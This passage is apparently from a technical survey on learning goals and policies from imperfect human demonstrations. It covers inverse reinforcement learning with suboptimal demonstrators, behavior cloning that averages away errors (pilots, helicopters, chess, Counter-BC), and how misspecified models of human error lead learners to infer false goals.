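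The demonstrators were programs moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six of them planned without random noise. One was optimal, one was shortsighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, one was underconfident, and two gave too much weight to nearby rewards. Another six used the same planners with noise added. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and Shah and colleagues scored the inferred reward by how much true reward an agent could collect when planning with it.

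On average, the version with some known rewards reached 89.5% of the maximum, and the version that assumed a nearly optimal demonstrator reached about 86%. The same kind of network scored 79.7% when it assumed noisy rationality and 67.0% when it assumed perfect optimality. When Shah and colleagues trained the planner and reward together without starting from an optimal planner, the score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted behavior best, getting 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves right in grids with new walls, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. The learner could predict behavior while learning almost nothing about the goal, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

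Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural planner's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning method that assumed optimality recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with roughly 87% for the learned planners. Their full results only partly support this conclusion. The exact method averaged about 96% on the six demonstrators without noise but 48% on the six with noise, where the version with known rewards averaged 92%. None of the demonstrators was a person, and Shah and colleagues describe assuming one planner across tasks as a very strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different tasks.

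### Rewards that survive when nobody is optimal

A learner can assume only a limit on how badly people perform, without modeling how they err. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. The method keeps every reward function compatible with the limits.

Let $d$ record how often a policy takes each action in each situation, giving more weight to earlier steps. The total reward is then $r \cdot d$, and a demonstrator's shortfall under a reward function $r$ is

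$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r, d) = \max_{\tilde d}\, r \cdot \tilde d \;-\; r \cdot d$$

Each demonstrator $k$ has a declared limit $\epsilon^k$ on this shortfall. The feasible set contains the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling them down would shrink the shortfalls.

In the folder example, let this year's folder be worth $w$ and last year's $1 - w$. The office worker picks last year's, so her shortfall is $2w - 1$ if $w$ is above ½ and zero otherwise. A limit of 0.2 on her shortfall means that $w$ is at most 0.6. If $w$ is actually 1, her shortfall is 1, so that limit is false and excludes the right answer. The only correct limit is then 1, which excludes nothing. A colleague's choice of this year's folder is more informative under a limit of 0.2, because it excludes every $w$ below 0.4.

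The theory therefore assumes that the limits don't exclude any of the reward functions the learner hopes to recover. Adding demonstrators can then only shrink the feasible set or leave it unchanged. One of the paper's theorems guarantees a good result if the limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. The more interesting theorem doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal.

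Write $d^{*}$ for the optimal behavior that nobody demonstrated. Call a reward function $\tilde r$ bad if $d^{*}$ falls short by more than $\delta$ under it. The theorem requires that for each bad $\tilde r$ there is a demonstrator $k$ and a reward function $r'$ under which $d^{*}$ really is optimal, such that

- the demonstrator's shortfall under $r'$ lies between $\epsilon^k - \delta$ and $\epsilon^k$, so the declared limit is nearly tight;
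- $(\tilde r - r') \cdot (d^{*} - d^k) > 0$, so a change from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ widens the demonstrator's gap to $d^{*}$.

Then every bad reward function drops out of the feasible set, because

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\tilde r, d^k) = \mathrm{SubOpt}(\tilde r, d^{*}) + \tilde r \cdot (d^{*} - d^k) > \delta + (\epsilon^k - \delta) = \epsilon^k$$

and the demonstrator would exceed the limit. Whichever reward function the learner picks from the set, the optimal behavior falls short by at most $\delta$.

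This works when different people are good at different things. Kim and colleagues tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The optimal behavior under the learned reward fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled data, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks with up to five demonstrators, each of whom could use one of five tools. The learned model ranked the fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five.

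The method is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because its limits are assumptions about the planner that don't come from the recordings. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. No limit can rule out a version of the indifferent reading in which every action is worth the same, because any behavior is optimal under that reward function. To avoid choosing it, the method looks for a reward function that puts the demonstrators as far as possible above some baseline policy. The learner has to assume that this baseline is much worse than the demonstrators.

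Adding demonstrators helps only if they don't all make mistakes at the same step. If everyone in the office saves to last year's folder, an accurate limit on each person's error has to allow for that mistake, and in the one-choice example, adding more of them never shrinks the feasible set.

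## When can a learner average mistakes away?

Five colleagues file the same expense claim, and one of them swaps two digits in the amount. A learner that follows the majority will enter the right amount without knowing why people swap digits, as long as such swaps are the exception.

### Copying the mixture

By default, behavior cloning reproduces the demonstrators' error rate instead of following the majority. Suppose that in some situation 80% of the recordings show the right action and 20% show a wrong one. The average training penalty, $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, is lowest, at about 0.50, when the policy gives the right action 80% probability and the wrong one 20%. A policy that gave the right action 99% would have an average penalty of about 0.93, because its penalty on the recordings of the wrong action would be so large, and training would pull it back toward 80%.

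Errors add up over a long task. If an agent picks each action at random with the learned probabilities, its chance of completing ten steps without an error is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Another agent can use the same trained model but always take the most common action, and it makes no errors.

The perfect record assumes enough recordings to show which action really is the most common. With only five independent demonstrations of a choice between two actions, each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

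$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If each demonstration independently shows the intended action with probability $p = 80\%$, the majority of five demonstrations is correct 94% of the time. An agent that follows the majority of five new demonstrations at each of ten steps chooses correctly at every step about 55% of the time. With 25 demonstrations per step, it does so more than 99% of the time.

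When $p$ is 40%, the majority of five demonstrations is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than copying one person at random. With 25 demonstrations, the majority is right only 15% of the time. This could easily happen in an office where most of the staff believed that expense claims don't involve tax.

### What has to be true of the errors

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose each person is still right 80% of the time, but in 10% of cases a badly designed screen misleads everyone. The majority of five is then right about 89% of the time instead of 94%, and adding more demonstrators cannot raise it above 90%.

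The right action also has to be more common than any single wrong one. With only two options, errors must be a minority, but with more options they can be the majority. If 40% of people pick the right folder and the rest spread evenly over six wrong ones, the right folder will still be the most common choice, given enough recordings.

This has to hold in each situation separately, and a high average accuracy can hide a situation where it doesn't. Suppose people fill in a ten-step form and are right 80% of the time overall, but about 86% of the time on nine of the steps and 30% on the tax field. An agent that samples actions in the same proportions as people completes about 7% of forms correctly. An agent that always takes the most common action completes none correctly, because it gets the tax field wrong every time.

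Some actions are quantities, such as how far to push a joystick, and here a learner can take an average instead of a vote. If each of $n$ people misses the intended value by an error with mean $b$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two people's errors have correlation $\rho$, then the average $\bar a$ misses it by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar a - a^*)^2\big] = b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

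Only the last term shrinks as $n$ grows. Suppose 25 people guide a robot arm to a cup with independent errors of about 3 cm. Their average is typically off by 0.6 cm if the errors have no preferred direction. If a laggy joystick makes everyone overshoot by 2 cm on average, averaging does not remove that overshoot.

### Two good routes can average into a bad one

Averaging can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. If half the demonstrators steer 30 degrees left of an obstacle and half steer 30 degrees right, the average is to steer straight into it.

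Many robot policies have this problem because they represent the next action as a bell curve, which has only one peak. The curve that best fits these recordings is centered at zero degrees with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, so about 38% of the actions drawn from it fall within 15 degrees of straight ahead. Always taking the curve's most likely action is worse, because the robot then drives into the obstacle every time. When a model can't represent two separate routes, its most likely action differs from the most common action in the recordings.

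A vote avoids this failure by picking one side. Voting works for folders and menu items, but a person steering a car rarely repeats exactly the same angle, so the learner must first decide which angles count as the same choice.

### Pilots and their clones

Researchers who trained autopilots to imitate human pilots in the early 1990s noticed that the autopilot could fly more cleanly than the person it imitated. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) logged people's actions in a flight simulator and built an autopilot from the logs. According to Bain and Sammut's *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001), three people each flew the same seven-stage flight plan 30 times, which produced about 90,000 recorded events. A program then built decision trees from one person's data at a time, with separate trees for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps in each stage.

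A decision tree sorts situations by a series of questions, such as whether the plane's nose is above a certain angle, and ends each branch with an action. Some branches cover only a handful of recorded moments, and in noisy data many of these only fit errors. Cutting such a branch merges its situations with neighboring ones, and the tree then gives the whole group its most common action. The researchers cut more and more branches until the autopilot could no longer control the plane, and kept the smallest tree that still worked.

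The pilots' logs contained many spurious actions, both from inconsistency and from corrections after lapses of attention, but the autopilot flew very smoothly. Bain and Sammut call this the "clean-up effect" and attribute the same finding to a 1990 study by Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie. Pruning may not fully explain the smoothness, because the autopilot also set each control to an average of several recent values to keep the controls from jumping. This averaging would have smoothed the flight even if some errors had remained in the trees.

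Training on one pilot at a time mattered too. One pilot might hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle and another by adjusting the elevators. Both methods work, but a tree built from both pilots' data could easily have mixed them.

The clones could also fail entirely in situations outside the recorded range. Bain and Sammut attributed this to the clones having no representation of the goal. Pruning may have contributed, since the actions it removed included the pilots' recovery steps.

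### Several flawed flights, one intended path

Helicopter stunts are so hard to fly that a perfect demonstration may be impossible to get. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) therefore collected several imperfect flights of each stunt and tried to infer the flight the pilot intended. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) later wrote that repeated demonstrations are often "suboptimal in different ways", so together they may contain the intended path even if no single flight follows it.

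The flights can't simply be averaged second by second. If one flip starts slightly later than another, the helicopter may be upside down in the first recording at a moment when it is upright in the second, and the average would be a helicopter on its side. Coates and colleagues handled this by treating each flight as a noisy copy of the intended path that may also run fast or slow in places. In simplified form, the position in flight $k$ at time $t$ is

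$$y^k_t = z_{\tau_k(t)} + \text{noise}$$

where $z$ is the intended path and $\tau_k$ matches the clock in flight $k$ to the right point along that path. The algorithm has to find both. Given a guess at the path, it can line up each flight with it, and given the alignment, it can combine the flights into a better estimate of the path. It repeats this until the two agree.

Coates and colleagues report that the helicopter flew better than the expert's demonstrations in every case. It performed the first autonomous loops and tic-tocs, as well as a complete airshow with transitions between stunts. It improved on the expert partly because of averaging, and partly because the aligned flights supplied data for accurate models of how the helicopter behaves at each point of a stunt, which greatly improved the control.

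The setting was also favorable because the pilot was an expert and each set of recordings captured attempts at a single, known stunt. The method can also use prior knowledge about a maneuver, such as that a flip should happen in place, which offers some protection against errors that repeat in the same direction. If the pilot drifted forward in every flip, averaging would preserve the drift, but a learner given the prior knowledge that the helicopter should stay in place could remove it.

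### Favoring the common action

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, proposed a way to concentrate training on the common actions in a fixed set of recordings that mixes good and bad behavior. Their method needs no quality labels or trial runs. It first trains an ordinary clone, then trains a new policy on the same recordings, weighting each recorded action by the probability that the old policy assigned to it, so that unlikely actions count for less (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). The new policy then supplies the weights for the next round.

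The effect is easy to calculate in a single situation with plenty of data. If an action's share of the recordings is $p(a)$, the first clone reproduces $p(a)$, and the policy after $k$ rounds of reweighting is

$$\pi_k(a) = \frac{p(a)^{k+1}}{\sum_{b} p(b)^{k+1}}$$

The table applies this to a choice between one right and one wrong action.

| Rounds of reweighting | Probability of the right action, from 80% of recordings | Ten steps without error | Probability of the right action, from 40% of recordings |
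|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 11% | 40% |
| 1 | 94% | 55% | 31% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 86% | 23% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 96% | 16% |

The procedure corrects errors that appear in a minority of the recordings but reinforces errors that appear in most of them. Sagheb and Losey point out this weakness. Nothing in the procedure can detect the problem, because the weights come from the same recordings the learner is trying to correct.

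An agent can get the same effect after training by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. At temperature $T$, a model normally picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $p(a)^{1/T}$. A temperature of 1 reproduces the learned mixture, 0.25 matches the last row of the table, and a temperature near zero almost always gives the most common action.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, built chess models that beat the players they learned from by averaging away the players' mistakes. They proved that a model that reproduces the mixture of players exactly can't do better on average than the best player, provided that every player contributes equally in every position, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At low temperature, however, the model effectively takes a majority vote among the players. They proved that this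 can beat the best player both when the data comes from a single player who sometimes moves at random and when it comes from a group in which each player plays well in some positions and randomly in all the others.

The experiment used models with 50 million parameters, trained on human games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players rated up to a certain limit, and it predicted the next move from the text of the game so far, without a board or the rules. Each model's rating was estimated from 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500.

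The gain came mostly from a few positions. The low temperature raised the 1000-rated model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder and that different players blunder in different places.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a noisy 2000-rated one. Better players' mistakes would then come more from shared gaps in understanding, which averaging can't fix. In support, they found that people's moves in common positions varied less in the higher-rated data. But they could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which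 left out most of the middle of the game. The two models that did outplay their training players also reached about the same rating, so the limit may partly be how well a small model can play without the board as input.

Most positions after the opening occur only once in the data, so the model can't take the vote by counting the moves played in each position. It has to group similar positions together, much as a pruned decision tree does. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as the removal of errors, and say it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond what human experts could devise.

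### Looking for an action that nobody showed

Voting and reweighting can only choose among recorded actions. This is a limitation when people demonstrate with a joystick, because a person may never push it exactly as far as she meant to. Counter-BC, which Sagheb and Losey introduced in 2025, lets the learner pick a nearby action that nobody demonstrated. It uses only the recordings, while other methods estimate each demonstrator's skill or ask people to rank the demonstrations.

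It starts from the error model $a = a^* + \varepsilon$, but the learner doesn't try to estimate $\varepsilon$ directly. Instead it collects every action $a'$ within the radius $\Delta$ of the recorded one:

$$C(s,a) = \{\, a' : \lVert a' - a \rVert \leq \Delta \,\}$$

To weight the actions in this set, the learner uses its own current policy, restricted to the set:

$$\tilde\pi(a' \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a' \mid s)}{\sum_{z \in C(s,a)} \pi(z \mid s)}$$

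Training then minimizes

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \;\sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} -\,\tilde\pi(a' \mid s)\, \log \pi(a' \mid s)$$

For each recorded pair, the inner sum splits into two parts:

$$H(\tilde\pi) \;-\; \log \pi\big(C(s,a) \mid s\big)$$

The first part is the entropy of the restricted policy, which is low when the policy strongly favors one action in the set. The second part is small when the policy puts nearly all its probability on actions in the set. The policy therefore has to concentrate on one action and stay close to what the teacher did, but it doesn't have to reproduce any particular recording.

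Suppose three people face almost the same approaching puck and move the paddle at speeds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. With a radius of 0.25, every speed between 0.35 and 0.45 is within the radius of all three, so the learner can settle on 0.4, which nobody used. With a radius of 0.1, no single speed is close enough to all three, so the policy has to compromise. With a radius of 1, any speed from −0.4 to 1.2 works, so the demonstrations hardly constrain the choice.

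The preference for simple policies comes partly from the neural network. Its output tends to change gradually between similar situations, so when several actions are acceptable, it tends to learn ones that vary smoothly. With a radius of zero, the method is ordinary behavior cloning. With an unlimited radius, any confident policy gets a perfect score, even one that does the same thing in every situation. In Sagheb and Losey's simulation, a teacher noisily demonstrates a V-shaped function. A moderate radius smooths out the noise, while a very large one lets the learned function drift away from the V.

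They recommend scaling the actions to a standard size and using a radius between 0.2 and 0.5. They also warn that a radius much larger than the teacher's errors can make the policy worse than plain cloning.

### Tests with 20 people

The 20 participants practiced briefly, then demonstrated three simulated tasks: crossing an intersection, balancing a pole on a cart and driving around a racetrack. A fourth simulated task used existing recordings of six people moving a can with a robot arm. Sagheb and Losey compared Counter-BC with plain cloning, cloning with a short memory, Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting, and a method that gives more weight to situations where the teachers seem skilled.

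Averaged over different amounts of human and simulated data, Counter-BC scored 10% higher than plain cloning on the intersection task, 39% higher on the pole task and 21% higher on the can task. It scored 2,370% higher on the racetrack, but a ratio that large probably means that plain cloning scored close to zero. Reweighting sometimes beat Counter-BC when a simulated teacher acted perfectly most of the time and randomly otherwise. In that setting the most common action is the right one, so the learner doesn't need to look for alternatives.

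For the air hockey test, each person controlled a real robot arm with a joystick for two recorded minutes. The researchers pooled the data and trained each method on samples equivalent to 10 to 160 seconds of play, repeating the process 50 times per method. Counter-BC hit the puck more often than plain cloning, reweighting and the skill-weighted method, and took less time per hit. It didn't beat the skill-weighted method on distance traveled per hit, but robots using that method mostly stayed near their starting position and missed.

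The experiments provide less evidence about errors that share a direction. The simulated errors had no directional bias, and Counter-BC has no obvious way to detect one. If every participant struck the puck slightly too far left, a policy that did the same would be just as simple as the correct one and closer to the recordings. All the methods used Gaussian (bell-curve) policies, so the experiments don't show how Counter-BC compares with plain cloning by a model that can represent two separate routes.

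The radius also needs a sensible measure of distance. Nearby joystick positions produce similar movements, but 1,520 is numerically far from 1,250, and a filing system has no natural distance between last year's folder and this year's. Sagheb and Losey suggest a smaller radius or a custom measure for such tasks. A measure that counted swapped digits would put 1,520 close to 1,250, but an engineer would have to know about digit swaps to choose it.

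### When the variation was intended

Sagheb and Losey expect Counter-BC to remove some variation that the demonstrators intended. If demonstrators sometimes steer a robot left around an obstacle and sometimes right, it will probably learn to pass on only one side. This does little harm if both sides are always clear, but if the demonstrators went left whenever someone was standing on the right, and the robot's cameras didn't capture that person, a policy that always goes right is dangerous. The problem is worse when demonstrators have different goals, because the learner will probably settle on one person's task and ignore the others.

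Whether averaging preserves a rare but intended action can depend on what the learner counts as one situation, as the office worker's check for double payment shows. Suppose she looks at her colleague's spreadsheet only when they shared a hotel, which happens on one trip in ten. If the learner treats all trips as one situation, the check appears in 10% of recordings, and an agent that takes the most common action will never do it. Sampling actions at their recorded frequencies hardly helps, since the agent would check a random tenth of all claims and miss nine out of ten shared trips. If the learner treats shared trips as a separate situation, the check appears in every recording of them, so an agent that takes the most common action will do it on every shared trip.

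Dividing the recordings this finely leaves fewer demonstrations of each situation, which makes mistakes harder to average away. A hundred recordings would contain about ten shared trips, and splitting those by country or hotel might leave two or three of each. The same tradeoff arose with the pilots' decision trees, because a branch based on only a few examples could reflect either an accident or a rare exception that the pilot intended.

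When demonstrators have different goals, Sagheb and Losey suggest sorting the recordings by intent before training. That would work for the hotel check if someone noticed that the odd detours all came from shared trips.

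## How does a mistake turn into a false goal?

If a learner takes the office worker's habit of saving to last year's folder as a sign of what she wants, it infers a false goal. It can then pursue that goal in situations that nobody recorded.

Whether this happens depends on what the learner assumes about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that it has to assume something.

### Noisy rationality

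Most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning assume that people act optimally or do so with some random noise, according to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A common noisy version is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It gives the probability that a person takes action $a$ in situation $s$ as

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

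Here $Q(s,a)$ is the action's value, the total reward she can expect if she takes it and then acts as well as possible. The sum over all her available actions makes the probabilities add up to 1. She might choose even a terrible action, but the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value.

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better action. At zero she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she gets closer to always choosing the better one. If the right folder is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, she picks the right one 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Skalse and Abate call $\beta$ a temperature, but it works the opposite way from the chess models' temperature, which makes choices more random as it rises.

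Under the formula, worse errors are less likely, so serious errors should be rare. If someone keeps doing the same thing, the formula implies that either the alternatives are hardly better or she wants to do it. It doesn't allow for a habit that makes her choose the worse option every time.

### Three saves to the wrong folder

Suppose the office worker means to save to this year's folder but saves to last year's in all three recordings. The learner considers two possible goals, one for each folder. Under each goal, the matching folder is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and $\beta$ is 3. Before seeing any recordings, the learner favors this year's folder by 9 to 1.

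If she wants this year's folder, the probability that she saves to last year's is

$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{3} + e^{0}} \approx 0.047$$

If she wants last year's folder, the probability is about 0.953. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies its odds by the ratio of these two numbers, which is $e^3$, or about 20. A single wrong save is therefore enough to put the false goal ahead by 2.2 to 1. If the learner assumes that errors are independent, it multiplies by 20 again for each further save:

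$$\frac{P(\text{last year's} \mid \text{three saves})}{P(\text{this year's} \mid \text{three saves})} = \frac{1}{9} \times e^{3} \times e^{3} \times e^{3} \approx \frac{8{,}103}{9} \approx 900$$

The learner now favors a goal she never had by 900 to 1.

A second learner uses the same values and the same starting odds, but it allows a 50% chance that a habit determined all three saves, whatever she wanted. If she wants last year's folder, the probability of the three saves is

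$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.953^3 \approx 0.932$$

and if she wants this year's, it is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.047^3 \approx 0.500$$

The ratio is only about 1.86, so the true goal stays ahead by 9 / 1.86, or about 5 to 1. The first learner counted three separate pieces of evidence, while the second considered that one habit might have produced all three.

| Wrong saves in the recordings | Odds if errors are independent | Odds with a 50% chance of a habit |
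|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 to 1 for last year's folder | 4.8 to 1 for this year's folder |
| 3 | 900 to 1 for last year's folder | 4.8 to 1 for this year's folder |
| 10 | About 1.2 trillion to 1 for last year's folder | 5.6 to 1 for this year's folder |
| 30 | About 10³⁸ to 1 for last year's folder | 7.3 to 1 for this year's folder |

More recordings of the same kind make the first learner more certain of the wrong answer. The second learner moves back toward its starting odds of 9 to 1, because a long unbroken run of saves to last year's folder looks more like a habit than a preference. Even a person who wanted that folder would slip about once in 20 saves.

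The habit doesn't have to be that likely. If the second learner allows only a 10% chance of the habit, the two goals are about equally likely after three saves. With a 1% chance, the odds favor the false goal by about 9.5 to 1, still far below 900 to 1.

Lowering $\beta$ helps much less. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, the true goal is still twice as likely as the false one after three wrong saves, but the false goal becomes more likely at the fifth. Treating her as noisier only delays the wrong conclusion, because the learner still assumes that she is more likely to choose what she wants.

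### When a wrong model still finds the right goal

Many departures from noisy rationality do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones a learner can tolerate if it has unlimited data. They represent the learner's model as a function $f$ from rewards to behavior, and the person's real way of acting as another function $g$. If her true reward is $R^*$, the learner observes $g(R^*)$ and settles on a reward $R_h$ that explains it:

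$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The model is robust to this particular error if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. Two rewards can be considered equivalent if they make the same policies optimal. By that standard, a learner that assumes noisy rationality succeeds as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often in every situation. The exact probabilities don't matter. If the office worker saved to this year's folder 60% of the time, the learner would eventually find the right goal, even though the model expects her to get it right 95% of the time.

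The folder habit breaks the condition because she picks the wrong folder more often than any other. Following the majority also fails in this case, so inferring a goal with this model offers no extra protection against errors that outnumber the right action.

A stricter standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order. This matters if the best option is unavailable and the agent has to pick the second best. By this standard, a learner that assumes noisy rationality can tolerate only one error, a wrong $\beta$. A learner that assumes perfect optimality can't tolerate any error, even by the easier standard.

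These results are all-or-nothing. Skalse and Abate thought that if a learner had a nearly correct assumption about, say, how much people discount the future, it would probably infer a nearly correct reward. Their next paper showed that this isn't guaranteed.

### Small errors in the model

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Reward functions at distance 0 rank all policies in the same order, and those at distance 1 rank them in the opposite order. Most pairs are largely unrelated and about 0.5 apart.

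Part of a learner's model is the discount rate, which says how much less a person values a reward that comes one step later. Suppose the office worker can submit her claim directly or open a preview screen first. Take any reward function, and add a bonus of 90 for opening the preview and a penalty of 100 for submitting from it. If she values a reward one step away at 0.9 of its full worth, the additions cancel:

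$$90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$$

So two people who both discount at 0.9 behave identically, even if one has the bonus and penalty in her reward and the other doesn't. A learner that assumes 0.91 infers the same reward for both of them. But at that rate the bonus and penalty are together worth −1, so the preview has a different value under each person's reward. If the bonus and penalty were a thousand times larger, the difference would be 1,000 and could outweigh everything else in the reward. The learner must then be badly wrong about at least one of the two people.

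Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount rate, however small, can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one, and the inferred reward may then be no better than one picked at random. The same applies to errors about where actions lead, such as how often a form fails to submit. Some error in the discount rate is hard to avoid, because studies of people's rates disagree widely.

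Another of their theorems concerns small changes in behavior. If $\beta$ is 3 and this year's folder is worth 0.01 more than last year's, she picks it 50.75% of the time. If it's worth 0.01 less, she picks it 49.25% of the time, so a shift of 1.5 percentage points reverses the inferred goal. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't help, since the folders could be worth 10 and 10.01. This result seems less worrying than the one about discounting, because the distance measure ignores the size of the loss. It counts the reversal as the worst possible error, even though picking the wrong folder reduces her reward by only 0.01 per form.

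These are all worst-case results, so one troublesome pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, even if inference works for most others. People probably don't have huge offsetting feelings about a preview screen, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting which rewards the learner may consider could remove such cases. The engineer would then have to make sure that the restriction didn't also exclude what the person wants.

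### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also began with a negative result, for actions on a continuous scale such as the speed of a paddle. For any model and any set of recordings, they could construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong.

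In Hong and colleagues' simplest example, actions range from 0 to 1 and the only recorded action is 1. The demonstrator actually prefers low numbers, but she greatly overvalues a tiny range around 1. Because the range is so small, her behavior as a whole barely differs from the model's predictions. The learner infers from the recorded 1 that she prefers high numbers. They consider this unlikely in practice, since the bias has to occur at exactly the recorded actions.

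Their main result limits the error under further assumptions. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that define the person's true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the learner's estimate of them. Let $\pi^*$ be her real policy, and $\tilde\pi$ the policy the model predicts for someone with her true reward. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

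$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the model predicts her actions. The bound uses its average over the situations she encounters, and halving that average halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

The constant $c$ comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means roughly that the evidence from any action points toward one region of possible rewards. Hong and colleagues give an ice cream example, in which making chocolate more rewarding should never lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. They also give a counterexample, a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when a certain reward is low or high, but not when it is in between. Their other main assumption is that exactly one reward function fits the data best.

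The bound doesn't prevent a large error in the reward in the folder example. The model gives a probability of 4.7% to something the office worker does every time, so the divergence at that step is $-\ln 0.047$, or about 3. If she had picked the right folder 90% of the time instead of the predicted 95%, the divergence would have been about 0.02. A fixed habit makes the model very wrong at that step, so the bound allows a correspondingly large error in the reward.

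Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a learner's model of the demonstrator affect the reward it infers. They used small grids where a simulated demonstrator could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3, and the learner had to infer the goal's value. Some demonstrators underestimated how often they would stray off course, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model. The researchers found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, where the learner had to infer the location of the landing pad.

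In a test with real people, the researchers recorded ten players of Lunar Lander and trained a clone to imitate them, using the pooled recordings. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then blended the clone with the learner's model, which assumed a near-perfect pilot. The more the model resembled the clone, the more accurately the learner located the pad. This is encouraging evidence that better models of people help, but the clone also stood in for the players whose goal the learner was inferring. A learner watching an office worker would not have a copy of the worker's habits to correct its model with.

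### What separates the two results

The optimistic bound and the pessimistic theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits best, which excludes the preview example, where the rewards with and without the bonus and penalty fit equally well. Their experiments also left only one number unknown, either the value of a goal or the position of a pad, so the learner couldn't infer large offsetting rewards. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward function unless someone restricts the choice.

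The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the numerical difference between the true and inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate object that doubling every reward can make this difference large without changing any decision, while changing a reward from 0.01 to −0.01 barely affects it but reverses the decision. They also point out that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds for real behavior. Hong and colleagues mention similar limitations and warn that someone who relies on the bound when its assumptions fail could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

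The hopeful result therefore seems a better guide when an engineer already knows the form of the goal and is missing only a quantity or two. It is less reassuring when an agent watches someone work and tries to learn what she cares about in general.

### Options she never noticed

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both bags concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

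In the noisy-rationality formula, this is an error in the denominator, which should sum over only the options the person considered. If the office worker has never noticed the toolbar button, the menu path is her only way to submit the form. She takes it with probability 1 whatever she prefers, so her choice is not evidence of a preference. A learner that assumes she knows about the button would treat each use of the menus as evidence that she prefers them and, with the values from the folder example, would multiply the odds of that preference by 20 each time.

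Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four grids that contained lava and a goal. The simulated person picked the best route she knew of, and the robot inferred from it how she felt about lava and about spending time on the grid. The researchers compared the robot's performance with how well it would have done if it had known her real options. The typical error made no difference to performance. When the best route was available to her and the robot's only error was to assume she had more or fewer options than she did, the harmful and helpful cases canceled out on average.

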